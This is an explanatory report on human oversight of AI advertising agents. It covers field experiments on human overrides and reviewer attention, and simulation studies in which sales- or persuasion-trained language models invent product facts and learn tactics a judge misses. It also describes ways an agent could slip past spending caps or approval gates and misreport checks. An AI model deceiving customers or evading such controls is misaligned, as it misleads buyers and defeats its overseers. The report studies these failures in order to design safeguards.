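Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly paired 2,234 online workers with either a human partner or an agent built on GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. Each team had 40 minutes to make advertisements from scratch for a think tank's annual report, using a chat window and a shared workspace for text and pictures. The agent could write, edit, choose pictures and generate new ones, but only the person could submit an advertisement, so each human-AI team in effect had an approval gate.

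People working with an agent each submitted 50% more advertisements than people paired with another person, about 5.8 compared with 3.9. Human pairs still submitted more as a team, about 7.6, because they had two workers. Both members of a human pair also had to confirm each submission, which probably slowed them down. Nobody worked alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much the agent added to one person's output.

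Ju and Aral then asked 1,168 other people to rate the advertisements on a seven-point scale. Text from teams with an agent scored 0.32 points higher than text from the other teams, but their images scored 0.14 points lower. Raters were equally likely to say they would click on advertisements from either group. Teams with an agent also wrote text that varied less from one advertisement to the next. That would be a drawback for a company building a message library, because an agent learns little from testing headlines that are nearly the same.

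People sent 56% more messages when working with the agent than with a human colleague, with more instructions and less small talk, and made 73% fewer edits to the text themselves. When they praised the agent's work, its share of the writing rose by 6.6 percentage points over the next few minutes. People who left more of the writing to the agent produced higher-rated text, but their images were not clearly better. They chose how much to hand over, so other differences between them could explain this.

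In early 2025, Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where people saw them 4.9 million times and clicked 7,546 times. The two kinds of team did about equally well. Click-through rates were an estimated 1% lower for teams with agents, give or take about 5 percentage points, and the experiment detected no difference in cost per click or in how long visitors spent reading the report.

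Yet Ju and Aral also calculate that working with an agent raised clicks by about 1% through better text. The figure comes from multiplying two estimates. Having an agent raised the text rating by 0.322 points, and each extra point of text quality went with a click-through rate about 3.5% higher:

0.322 × 3.5% ≈ 1.1%

The 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.2%. The advertisements got roughly 150 clicks per 100,000 showings, so the gain is one or two extra clicks per 100,000 showings.

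Ju and Aral reconcile this with the lack of an overall difference by arguing that better text and worse images cancel out. They see this as an example of the jagged frontier, the uneven mix of tasks that AI does well and badly. Their own estimates don't support that explanation for clicks, because image ratings had almost no relationship with the click-through rate. A simpler explanation is that a test with a margin of 5 points can't detect a gain of 1%. The link from text to clicks is also weaker evidence than the rest, because nobody randomised text quality. A careful person may write clearer text and also make better choices that the ratings missed.

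Cost per click fits their explanation a little better, since weaker images may have raised it while stronger text lowered it, but neither effect was statistically significant. GPT-4o and DALL-E 3, the image generator it used, are well behind current models, which may no longer have the same weakness in images.

A companion paper, *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2025), examined the 1,258 people who had worked with an agent. The researchers had randomly assigned each agent a high or low level of five personality traits and instructed it to behave accordingly. The worst combination was an extraverted person with a conscientious agent, which lowered the rated quality of the advertisements by 0.39 standard deviations. In the three worst combinations, the agents pushed back slightly less and took direction slightly more readily. A compliant agent may therefore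 be easier to supervise but produce worse work, though the chat logs are only suggestive evidence for this explanation.

### When overriding the software pays

Pricing and stock decisions offer better evidence on human judgement because researchers can measure profit. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2024), in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, worked with an American metals retailer whose salespeople price each customer's order. They built a model of each salesperson from that person's past prices. The salesperson then saw the model's price for randomly chosen quotes and could accept, adjust or ignore it.

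Over eight working days and more than 2,000 quotes, profits were 11% higher on quotes that came with the model's recommendation. The model did better even though it had learned only from the salespeople and had no information about whether a customer on the phone sounded desperate. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer attribute its advantage to consistency. A person may price the same order differently after a bad morning, or give too much weight to a customer's vivid remark.

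They also simulated what would have happened if the model had set every price itself, and found that profits would have been 4.9% higher than with the salespeople's prices. If a second program had assigned each quote to the model or the salesperson, whichever it predicted would do better, profits would have been 7.8% higher. Letting people price selected quotes would therefore have raised profits by almost 3% compared with full automation. These figures depend on an estimate of how customers respond to prices, so they aren't comparable with the 11% from the live trial.

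Merchants at a car-parts retailer reduced profitability by 5.77% on average when they overrode software that recommended removing certain products from certain stores, according to *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020). For each product, the company followed the software in a random 15% of stores and the merchants' decisions in the rest. The overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing, presumably because future demand is hard to predict from a short sales history, but lowered profits on mature and declining products.

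*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a later experiment in which merchants at a spare-parts chain could change the sales forecast that went into the stock software, rather than the decision that came out. The trial involved 24 merchants and 17,476 products, and the merchants' adjustments raised profitability by 4.92% compared with automation alone.

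The two experiments differed in more than the step at which people intervened, so they can't prove that the step made the difference. Still, for the shoe shop, it seems sensible to have people correct the software's information and leave the calculation to the software. The shop's manager may know that a marathon is coming to town, but is unlikely to work out by hand what this means for the bids on forty advertisements.

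The largest experiments come from the fashion retailer Zalando, where algorithms set prices and specialists in each type of clothing can override them with a different discount. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) first reports an experiment on 32,000 products for which the company's forecasts suggested that a specialist's price would do badly. The researchers blocked a random share of those price changes, and profits rose. The changes with the worst forecasts also had the worst results.

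The researchers then extended the test to 650,000 products and blocked every kind of human change. This reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profit, because it also blocked changes that scored well in the forecasts, which had been raising profits. The specialists had one disadvantage in that they set the same discount in every country, whereas the algorithm could vary it, but they also knew about fashion trends that had not yet shown up in the sales data.

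*Forecast value added in demand planning*, by Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that human adjustments improved accuracy for just over half of products. Upward adjustments were more likely to reduce accuracy, while downward ones usually improved it, especially when they were large. A marketing manager who tells the agent to expect record sales from a new shoe should therefore probably have to give a reason.

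| Source | Where people did better | Where the software did better |
|---|---|---|
| Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer | Unusual or complex orders | Routine orders |
| Kesavan and Kushwaha | Growing products | Mature and declining products |
| Huelden and colleagues | Price changes with a good profit forecast | Price changes with a poor profit forecast |
| Fildes and colleagues | Large downward corrections | Upward corrections |

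Most of these results suggest that people help when they know something the data doesn't yet contain. Columbia Business School reports that salespeople were also useful for orders from new customers, who have no history for a model to learn from. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* likewise reports that managers at a large retailer improved forecasts when past data were limited or conditions uncertain. They did harm when colleagues pressured them or their incentives conflicted with the company's. For example, a sales manager with a bonus for volume has a reason to approve discounts that aren't in the company's interest.

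### Whether approval catches errors

An approver has to catch harmful changes, which is a different job from a merchant's search for a better price. In the expected-loss test, the value of review depends on *q*, the share of harmful changes that the reviewer catches, and none of these experiments measures *q*. They compare average profits, which a rare disaster barely affects unless it occurs during the trial.

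Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion without enough checking, could make *q* low. So could approval fatigue, the loss of care that sets in when requests keep coming. The fashion chain Zara provides evidence on the effect of workload. Its software recommends price cuts during clearance sales, and a manager in each country accepts or changes them. A pilot in 2008 raised revenue by almost 6%, but when Zara introduced the software widely in 2010, managers often ignored its recommendations.

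Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, analysed seven of these sales. In countries where Zara owned the shops, each additional price that a manager had to set was associated with a 6.8% rise in the probability of departing from the recommendation, and with larger departures. Franchise managers instead showed a weak tendency to follow the software more when they had more prices to set.

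Busy managers in Zara's own shops seem to have returned to their habits from before the software arrived, when they cut prices according to how quickly stock was selling and kept the number of separate prices low to save effort. Busy franchise managers let the software decide. Neither response looks like closer checking. The study can't establish that workload caused either response, since nobody assigned it at random. Still, the results are a reason not to use the override rate as a measure of attention, because a reviewer who rejects a third of an agent's proposals may be as inattentive as one who accepts them all.

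This fits earlier research, which is mixed. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite studies in which people avoided algorithms, and others in which they preferred an algorithm's advice even when it was wrong. Ju and Aral cite work showing that people put in less effort when an AI system's predictions are confident. A language-model agent can sound confident about anything, so approval requests may work better if they show the evidence instead of the agent's own assurances.

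People can also quickly come to trust an agent on the wrong kind of evidence. The people in Ju and Aral's experiment gave the agent more writing to do after it had pleased them, which made sense for headlines because they could judge the quality at a glance. But a false medical claim may be as well written as a true one. A manager who has approved fifty good headlines has learned that the agent writes well, and may therefore approve "prevents knee injuries" without checking whether it's true.

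Sometimes the approval process prevents the approver from seeing individual errors. At Zalando, pricing managers approve the specialists' changes in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check whether the overall level of discounts fits each country's limits, not individual prices. This may be a good way to control the total cost of discounts, but it can't catch one absurd price. The decision log should record what the approver checked, because a reader who sees only that somebody approved the batch could easily assume that a person had looked at every price.

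Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention software that priced a textbook at $23 million, and another error that put thousands of products on sale for a penny, costing the small businesses selling them up to £100,000. Minimum and maximum prices would have prevented both errors more reliably than a tired reviewer. Zalando's software already limits the size of discounts and how far a price can move in a week, so the experiments there measured what people add after guardrails have removed the worst mistakes. Human review might add much more at a company without such limits.

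A company can estimate its own *q* by planting errors. Suppose the shoe shop adds 20 bad headlines to the approval queue over two months and blocks them from being published even if the manager approves them. If the manager catches eight, the estimate of *q* is 40%. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%, but that would still be enough to rule out that the manager catches nearly everything. The planted errors should resemble the mistakes the company fears most, because catching spelling mistakes shows little about whether the manager would question a medical claim.

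### Clearer and fewer requests

People may review badly because companies ask them badly. Zara tested part of this by changing its software's display twice. Managers had been watching stock levels, while the software was designed to maximise revenue. Zara first added the revenue measure to the screen, which had no significant effect on how often managers followed the recommendations. It then added a reference point to show whether a figure was good or bad. With both changes in place, the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by 9.5 percentage points from 46.4%. The share changed only slightly among managers of Zara's own shops, who had begun to take the revenue measure into account before it appeared on the screen, according to the UCLA Anderson Review.

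People therefore needed to see the number beside something to compare it with. An approval request at the shoe shop might likewise show the current cost of a sale, $24, beside the target of $20.

The change at Zara made managers agree with the software more often, and Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca report that revenue rose. But the result doesn't show that the managers became better at spotting mistakes. When the software is wrong, a display that encourages agreement makes matters worse. A fair test of an approval screen would include some bad recommendations and count how many of them people reject.

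Some indirect evidence supports sending people fewer requests. The simulated program at the metals retailer sent salespeople only the orders they were likely to price better than the model, and it earned more than either the model or the salespeople did alone. Zalando's forecasts could similarly separate the human price changes worth keeping from the ones worth blocking. Neither company tested whether people with a shorter list examined each item more carefully.

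A shorter list of proposals helps only if managers read it carefully enough to make up for the harmful proposals the filter misses. Suppose the agent makes 200 proposals a week, of which ten are harmful, and a manager who reads them all catches four. A filter cuts the list to 40 proposals but lets three of the harmful ones through without review. To catch more than four of the remaining seven, the manager's catch rate has to rise from 40% to above 57%. If it rises to 80%, the manager catches five or six. If it rises only to 50%, the manager catches three or four, so the filter saves a lot of time but more harmful proposals get through on average.

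Measuring such an improvement takes more data than most companies have. A company could randomly assign each week to the full list or the short one and plant the same kinds of errors in both. By the sample-size formula from earlier, detecting a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 60% would take about 100 planted errors with each list. The shoe shop would need years to reach that number. A vendor whose approval screen hundreds of companies use could do it in a few weeks, if its customers agreed to let it test their staff.

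## Simulated markets: what agents do when rewarded for sales

None of the field experiments counted how often agents make false claims, and a company can't reasonably publish false claims as a test. Researchers can measure how often agents do this in a simulation, where language models play the customers and nobody really buys anything.

### Training a model on what sells

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches. Each model read the description of an electronic product from Amazon and wrote two pitches, under instructions to encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description".

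Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then played 20 customers with different biographies, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each customer read both pitches, wrote down some thoughts and had to buy one of the two products.

El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. Rejection fine-tuning keeps the pitch that most customers chose, together with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and trains the model to produce similar text. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict the customers' written thoughts, which may show which part of a pitch worked as well as which pitch won.

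After training on 1,024 products, each model competed with its untrained version to sell 1,024 different products. Evenly matched versions would each make half the sales.

| Model and training | Share of sales won | Misleading pitches before training | Misleading pitches after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
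| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

Rejection fine-tuning raised Llama's sales by 6.3 percentage points and its rate of misleading pitches by 5.7%. Text feedback raised sales by 5.9 points and the rate of misleading pitches by 14.0%, from 2.28% to 2.60%. The study's best-known result, that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, combines figures from different rows of the table.

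One of the products was a case for a Garmin sports watch. The untrained model's pitch didn't mention what the case was made of. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and after text feedback, "soft and flexible silicone material". The product description never mentioned silicone, so the model had no evidence for this claim, though the case may well be silicone.

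### How much deception the detector found

To find misleading pitches, El and Zou gave GPT-4o each pitch with its product description and asked whether the pitch recommended, justified or played down conduct that would probably count as unfair competition or a deceptive practice. This wording follows American consumer law. It is poorly suited to finding invented facts, because a pitch can make up what a product is made of without recommending or justifying anything, so GPT-4o may have missed some.

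Its results were also inconsistent across El and Zou's three runs. It flagged 18, 26 and 26 of the untrained Llama's 1,024 pitches, and 28, 26 and 26 of those Llama wrote after text feedback. The whole 14% rise comes from one run and averages three or four pitches per run.

El and Zou checked 20 sales examples by hand and agreed with the detector on 18. The detector was right about all ten acceptable pitches, but ten cases are too few to rule out an error rate as high as 26% on such pitches. Even a small error rate matters when only 2% or 3% of pitches are misleading. Wrongly flagging 1% of honest pitches would add about ten to each count of misleading pitches, three times the rise that El and Zou reported.

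The second set of experiments, which described customers by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, provides better evidence. Text feedback raised the average number of Llama's flagged pitches from 25 to 37, and all three counts after training were higher than all three before it. The rate of misleading pitches rose in all eight comparisons across both sets of customers, both models and both training methods. The comparisons aren't independent, because they share products and untrained models, but together they are stronger evidence of a small real increase than the 14% figure alone.

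Even if the increase in misleading pitches is real, it can't explain much of the extra sales. Suppose each of Llama's additional misleading pitches won over every customer who would otherwise have bought the rival product. In an even contest, that would be half the customers, so these pitches would explain only about 0.16 of the 5.9 points that Llama gained from text feedback. Unless the detector missed a great many misleading pitches, most of the gain came from better writing, which a company could keep while blocking false claims.

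### Real and simulated customers

El and Zou also asked people to compare pairs of pitches for 49 products and say which would make them more likely to buy. Participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The result is less certain than it looks, because the statistical test treated all 925 choices as independent even though they came from 38 people judging the same 49 products.

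This is good evidence that the persuasive writing also works on people. It provides almost no evidence about deception, because at a rate of 2.6% only one or two of the 49 pitches would have been misleading. Nobody spent money or received a product, whereas a real customer who opens the box and finds a leather watch case can return it and leave a bad review.

Simulated customers also resist a sale less often than real ones do. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a sample of these conversations, Chen had a language model write the customer's next message and compared it with the real one. Among people who never paid, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, but only 13.5% of the simulated ones did. For example, when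 a real customer wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked about the price.

The difference was largest after a sales pitch, when real customers seemed to be considering a purchase 45% of the time and simulated ones 75%. Telling the model that it could lose interest made it more resistant overall, but too resistant when it played people who did go on to pay. Chen studied one unusual service, and another language model classified the messages. Still, a company that trains an agent on simulated customers may teach it to push people who in real life would have left. In El and Zou's simulation, the customers couldn't leave.

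### A stronger effect in a simulated courtroom

A later study with a different design, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect. It used records of London criminal trials from 1674 to 1913. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and another model played a juror. The prosecutor could use only a fixed list of evidence, so invented facts were easier to identify than in a sales pitch. The prosecutor's reward was the change in the juror's stated probability of convicting.

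When the juror was hard to persuade, the prosecutor invented about one fact per trial before training and more than six afterwards. The effect carried over to a task closer to marketing, in which the model played a seller persuading someone to view a house. The larger of the two main models invented more than twice as many facts in that task after training only on trials.

Listing the permitted and forbidden tactics in the instructions reduced forbidden ones by 6% to 14% at first, but the benefit faded as training continued. Wei and colleagues then subtracted points from the reward for each forbidden tactic. This cut such tactics by more than half, mostly by reducing coercion, while distortions of fact were harder to remove. The penalty also made the models less persuasive than those trained without it. The same judge model applied the penalties and measured the improvement, so the prosecutor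 may partly have learned to use forbidden tactics in ways this judge didn't detect.

Some of the made-up claims seem to have been mistakes rather than lies. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising their own made-up claims as false. After the researchers trained the models to recognise false claims almost perfectly, the models still used forbidden tactics about as often as before. A company therefore shouldn't rely on the model that writes its advertisements to keep them truthful, even if that model can spot false claims when asked.

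*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulated online shops and compared markets where sellers had only a reputation to protect with markets that also had warranties. In the simulation, warranties nearly eliminated deception when sellers faced higher fees or debts, but in a price war deception was about as common with warranties as without. A shop could similarly subtract refunds from its agent's reward, but this would help only with claims that customers can check.

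### Advertising budgets in a simulated shop

An agent can also waste money without deceiving anyone. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which an agent starts with $80,000 and runs an international wholesale shop for 30 days. The agent chooses stock, prices and advertising budgets while rival sellers change theirs. The researchers, most of them at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, ran 15 models ten times each.

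In one of two runs compared in detail, GPT-5.6 Sol began with three small advertising tests, all of which lost money. It stopped two and cut the third to $2 a day. That campaign went on to make $151.82 after advertising costs, or $8.93 for every dollar spent. Over the whole run, Sol's advertising made $4.79 per dollar spent.

GLM-5.2 also identified a loss-making campaign, but repeatedly stopped and restarted it without lasting improvement. Its advertising lost $1.87 for every dollar spent. Because the loss exceeded the advertising spend, the orders themselves were losing money, and each extra sale added to the loss.

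This contrast comes from one run of each model. Sol's $151.82 came from about $17 of advertising, so one or two orders could account for it. Averaged over ten runs, GLM-5.2's advertising was profitable, returning $4.20 per dollar spent compared with Sol's $9.00. Yet GLM-5.2 finished with less money than it started with in nine of the ten runs, partly because of fines for trading without permits. Return on advertising is a proxy metric, and a good return here did not mean the business was making money.

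Pan and colleagues also tested fixed advertising rules. For each advertising dollar, starting with small tests added $21.45 to the shop's final worth, while spending without checking results added $4.94. The unchecked spending used almost six times the budget, so by the same figures it added roughly a third more money in total, although Pan and colleagues treat it as the bad strategy. An agent rewarded for return per dollar would choose the small tests and miss that extra profit. The shoe shop should judge its agent on total profit within a spending limit.

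A simulation can also restart from the same moment and try something else, which no real shop can do. In one test, researchers repeatedly copied a shop run by Qwen 3.8 Max, let the copies continue separately and kept the best. The final worth was $93,111 when they chose the best copies every day and $108,878 when they chose every five days. These are single results, but they fit how the simulation works. Stock takes days to arrive and sell, so the shop that looks best tomorrow may not be the best next month.

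*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) put eight AI-run companies in one market for 500 simulated days. Each set its own marketing budgets, prices, stock and research, among other things. The scores measure the whole company's profit and don't isolate marketing skill, so the agents' notes are more useful. Qwen 3.8 Max wrote itself explicit rules for when to reverse a change to a price or budget, and in its 11 profitable runs out of 24 it sold more for about the same marketing spend. Yan and colleagues offer the rules only as a possible explanation for Qwen's results. But writing the condition for reversal into the decision log before making a change takes almost no effort, and it might have stopped GLM-5.2 from restarting the same losing campaign.

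### Misreading the results

Cutting a losing campaign depends on identifying it correctly. *AD-Bench* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 225 questions from advertisers on a platform run by the Chinese technology company Tencent. An expert had worked out the steps for answering each question, and the researchers repeated them on current data to get the right answer. The best model overall, Claude Opus 4.7, answered 76.9% correctly on its first attempt.

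| Type of question | Example | Correct answers by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a figure | Total cost across all accounts yesterday | 96.8% |
| Calculate or compare | Growth in cost from one week to the next | 82.9% |
| Combine conditions and judge | Whether video and image ads both pass a click-through threshold | 61.4% |

Deciding which advertisement should get more money is usually a question of the hardest type. An agent that gets 61.4% of these right has only a 14% chance of getting four weekly reviews in a row right, if its errors are independent. Newer models probably do better. Many failures came from using the wrong tool or giving it the wrong dates, accounts or rules for crediting sales. The resulting answers can look entirely reasonable because the figures are real, even though they may be from the wrong week.

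Users may not notice when an agent's answer is wrong. Hu and colleagues used the test to improve Tencent's own agent, and its score rose from 57.6% to 70.2%. In a separate evaluation of the same versions, the share of users who gave a thumbs-up rose from 65.6% to 88.4%. The requests may have differed in difficulty, but users seem to have approved of some wrong answers. When the shoe shop's agent proposes a budget move, ordinary software should recalculate the cost per sale from the dates and accounts in the log before anyone considers the agent's reasoning.

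### New claims and approved ones

Simulations are most useful for harms that are too rare or too costly to study on real customers. In one Business Arena run, DeepSeek V4 Pro incurred $80,000 in fines for trading without permits, as much money as the shop started with.

Detecting rare harms also takes large samples. By the earlier sample-size formula, reliably detecting a rise in misleading pitches from 2.28% to 2.60% would take about 35,000 pitches from each version of the model. A shop could never publish that many, and doing so would mislead hundreds of customers. A simulation could produce them with little computing. All of El and Zou's main experiments took about 75 hours on a single processor, so researchers could run a larger test to find out whether the small increase is real.

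The increase hardly affects the shoe shop's decision about review, though. Suppose a reviewer spends $10 of time on each new pitch and catches 80% of the misleading ones. Leaving aside delays and wrongly refused pitches, review is worth its cost if a misleading pitch costs the shop more than about $550 at the untrained model's rate of misleading pitches, or about $480 at the trained model's rate. A false claim about injuries would cost far more than either amount, while an invented shoelace colour would cost less. The shop should therefore choose which new text to review by what it claims, as the expected-loss test suggested.

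A separate program could do some of the sorting by listing every factual claim in a draft, comparing each with the product record and holding back any that the record doesn't support. "Silicone" would then go to a person even if it sounded harmless. The shop can measure how often its own agent invents things by having it draft 300 pitches and checking them all before any are published. If none contains a false claim, the true rate is probably below 1%. The shop should repeat the test after the agent has learned from sales for a while, because agents in the simulations invented more after doing so.

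El and Zou retrained their models, as did Wei and colleagues. Many marketing agents instead use a fixed model with a record of what has sold, which neither study tested. The same pressure toward false claims could still arise, because a loop that keeps the best-selling headlines will keep a false one if it sells well.

An agent that only chooses among approved messages can't make up claims about a product's materials or medical benefits, but it can still show everyone the most exaggerated message. If the marketing manager approved 19 careful headlines and one that says "the last running shoe you'll ever need", an agent rewarded for sales may soon send mostly that one. The manager should approve a headline only if it would be acceptable for every customer to see it.

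## Technical specifications and platform settings: how limits on agents are enforced

The shoe shop could write "never spend more than $600 a day" into its agent's instructions. A language model will usually follow this, but it may misread the instruction, lose track of it among many others, or read a web page that contradicts it. Brinsa calls such an instruction a request, and calls a spending cap in the platform that makes the purchase a control. With a cap, ordinary software stops buying when the day's spending reaches the limit, whatever the agent has decided. *HOBA* similarly corrects any bid outside the permitted range.

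A cap protects the shop only if the agent's login can't raise it. Brinsa suggests giving each agent only the permissions its job needs. An agent that watches campaigns can have read-only access, and one that sets them up can prepare a campaign but not switch it on. If an agent earns permission to spend, the permission should specify the budget and limits.

A company can put a limit in several places, each with its own weakness.

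| Where the limit is | Example for the shoe shop | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | "Stay under $600 a day" | The model misreads or ignores the sentence |
| The agent's login | It can edit headlines but not budgets | Someone lends the agent a manager's login to save time |
| A gateway between the agent and the platform | Budget rises above 10% wait for the owner | The agent has a second connection that avoids the gateway |
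| The advertising platform | The account stops at $600 a day | The agent spends on another platform |
| The seller of the advertising space | The seller asks whether the order fits the shop's plan | Some sellers don't ask |

Three platforms with a $600 cap each allow $1,800 a day. Splitting the $600 into three fixed caps would keep total spending within the limit, but it would also stop the agent from moving money between platforms, which may be why the shop wanted an agent. To enforce one total while allowing these moves, the shop needs software that checks every purchase on every platform before it happens. Some platforms also treat a daily budget as an average and spend more on busy days, so the owner should check how each platform defines it.

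### What makes an approval gate real

Brinsa's first test of an approval gate is whether a campaign can go live before a person approves it. Everything an agent creates through AdCrunch, a small vendor's campaign management software, stays paused until a separate command starts it. This helps, but if the same agent can send both commands, it can still launch a campaign without human approval.

The approval also has to cover the exact configuration. Suppose the marketing manager opens a plan for $3,000, the agent raises it to $4,500, and the manager then clicks "approve" on the version still on screen. AdCrunch's *Campaign plan approve* ties the approval to the revision that the manager read, so the click would not cover the $4,500 version. AdCrunch also rejects an agent's edit if somebody else has changed the plan since the agent last read it, and the agent has to read the plan again.

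If someone makes a material change to a campaign plan after approval, the plan has to be approved again. AdCrunch's *Campaign plan update* explains that a real change to an approved plan returns it to draft. Each company has to decide which changes are material. For the shoe shop, changes to the budget, dates, audience, price, wording or destination page would count, but a change to the campaign's internal name would not.

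After a manager approves an advertisement, someone can add "prevents knee injuries" to the page it links to without changing the advertisement itself. A gate that checks only the advertisement's settings won't detect this. The shop could save a copy of the product description at approval and have software pause the advertisement if the description changes.

Even a gate that meets all these conditions can let a careless approval through. AdCrunch lets people approve plans that are half-written or that allocate more than the budget, because other checks run when the campaign starts. One approval also covers every draft item in the plan, including any that a colleague is still writing. The record therefore proves that a person approved the revision, but not that it was finished.

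The shop can test its approval gate in an afternoon, using the agent's login and a campaign with a one-dollar budget. The tester tries to start the campaign under three conditions: without approval, with a headline changed after approval, and with an expired approval. Each attempt should fail and leave an entry in the log.

### A $500,000 plan in AdCP

The Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) is an open standard that lets a buyer's agent find and buy advertising space from many sellers. It belongs to AgenticAdvertising.Org, a trade association in which brands, agencies, publishers and technology companies have equally weighted votes, according to AdCP's project page. Companies that pay for advertising and those that earn from it therefore both shape the rules.

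Its campaign governance feature adds a governance agent, a program that stores the advertiser's plan and checks whether proposed actions fit it. The agent can be ordinary software that applies fixed rules.

The example in the specification starts with a plan for a product launch in early 2026. The plan authorises $500,000 and assigns $275,000 (55%) to online video, $150,000 (30%) to display advertisements and $75,000 (15%) to audio. It also names two policies, one for an American law on children's privacy and one for alcohol advertising. The advertiser can add its own restrictions to such shared policies but can't relax them. Every change to the plan raises its version number, and each check applies to one version.

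The first check comes when the buyer's agent states what it intends to do, before it looks at sellers' offers. The second comes just before the purchase and covers the full order. The seller must also run this second check itself, by contacting the governance agent directly with credentials that the advertiser set up earlier. A buyer's agent that skipped the check, or wrongly reported that it had passed, would then fail the seller's check.

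The governance agent can approve the order, deny it or approve it with conditions. AdCP's technical reference *Interface CheckGovernanceResponse* explains that conditions name the fields to change and sometimes the exact values required. For example, a $150,000 order, all for audio, might fit the total budget but be twice the share allowed for audio. The governance agent might then require the order to be no larger than $75,000, and the buyer's agent would have to change it and submit it for another check. Approvals also expire, and according to the reference, an order whose approval has lapsed is no longer approved.

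After the purchase, the buyer's side reports the outcome. In the specification's example, it reports a completed purchase of $150,000, which leaves $350,000 of the $500,000 budget. The balance is only as accurate as these reports. A governance agent that counted only reported purchases could approve two $300,000 orders a minute apart, since each would fit within the full budget. To prevent this, it should reserve the money when it approves an order and release it if the order fails or the approval expires.

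A lost message can cause overspending too. If the seller's confirmation never arrives, the buyer's agent may send the same order again. AdCP's *Release notes* require a unique key on every order, and a seller that supports these keys recognises the repeat and returns its first answer. Sellers can declare that they don't support the keys. With those sellers, a repeated $150,000 order becomes a second purchase unless the buyer first checks whether the original went through.

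A log of the checks and outcomes stays available afterwards. Each seller receives a token that identifies its purchase, and the advertiser can share the log entries for that purchase without sharing the others. The plan's totals are private by default, which is sensible because a seller who knew the buyer had $350,000 left might raise its price.

### Proving which plan a check used

An advertiser might later have to show an auditor or a seller which plan was in force. For this, AdCP calculates a fingerprint, or hash, of the plan:

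plan_hash = base64url(SHA-256(JCS(plan)))

JCS writes the plan's data in a standard order and format, so two copies with the same content become identical. SHA-256 turns the result into a 256-bit number, and base64url writes that number as a 43-character fingerprint. Changing the budget from $500,000 to $500,001 produces a very different fingerprint.

Anyone who has the plan can repeat the calculation and compare the results. A seller normally doesn't have it, but can keep the fingerprint and ask for the plan if there is a dispute. A match proves that the check used this version of the plan, but not that the plan was sensible or that anybody read it before approving it.

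The governance agent also signs the token it issues, so a seller can verify who approved the purchase, which buyer and seller the approval covers, and when it expires. In version 3.0, sellers may pass the token on without verifying it. The technical reference requires sellers to verify it from version 3.1.

### How a person's decision enters AdCP

The example plan has its human-review flag switched off. When the flag is on, a person must review every action under the plan. The flag turns on automatically if any policy in the plan requires human review. In a code library for building AdCP systems, AdCP (2026) lists the categories that need human review: housing, lending, employment and pharmaceutical advertising, plus the high-risk uses in the European Union's AI Act. The plan format rejects any plan in the four advertising categories that has the flag off. Relaxing review on an existing plan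 requires a recorded human override, and entries can be added to the plan's revision history but not removed, so nobody can quietly delete the record.

A running-shoe shop falls into none of these categories, so if its agent proposed the knee claim, the flag would be off unless the shop had turned it on. But with the flag on, the manager would also have to review every routine purchase, and the experiments on busy managers give little reason to expect careful reading. Two plans would work better. The first would cover ordinary advertisements, with the flag off and a rule forbidding health claims. The second would cover any advertisement with a health claim, with the flag on.

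An earlier version of AdCP let the governance agent return "escalated", which halted the action until a person had reviewed it. The developers removed that response in a release candidate for version 3.0. A check that needs a person now stays open as a task, and the buyer's agent keeps checking for the result until the person decides. Digiday reports that the protocol allows responses to take days, which leaves time for human review. The person's decision comes back as an approval, a denial or a set of conditions, as an automatic decision does.

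This is simpler for software to handle, but a person's approval can look the same as one generated by a rule. The response format has no dedicated field for the reviewer's name, so the company needs to record the name in its own decision log.

The plan can also set a reallocation threshold, the amount the agent may move within the budget on its own. The threshold and the human-review flag replaced a cruder choice between full authority, limited authority and human approval. AdCP's developer guide, *Build a Governance Agent*, describes a monitor that compares actual spending with the plan and reports any departure beyond the threshold. Five moves of $10,000 in the same direction would count as $50,000, so the monitor helps catch small changes that add up.

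A governance agent can also be set to "enforce", "advisory" or "audit" mode, and only in "enforce" mode must it block a purchase that breaks the rules. Until version 3.0.1, logs from the audit and enforce modes looked alike, so someone reading a denial couldn't tell whether the purchase had gone ahead. The log now records the mode. Specifications like this describe the limits a company could enforce, so checking which ones it does enforce requires its settings and logs.

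Agents need a rule for outages, because software that can't reach a checker sometimes carries on without it. In AdCP, a seller whose account has a governance agent must check with it before committing any budget. If the governance agent doesn't respond, the seller reports a system error, and the buyer's agent tries again later. If the governance agent denies the request, the buyer's agent should change the order or consult somebody.

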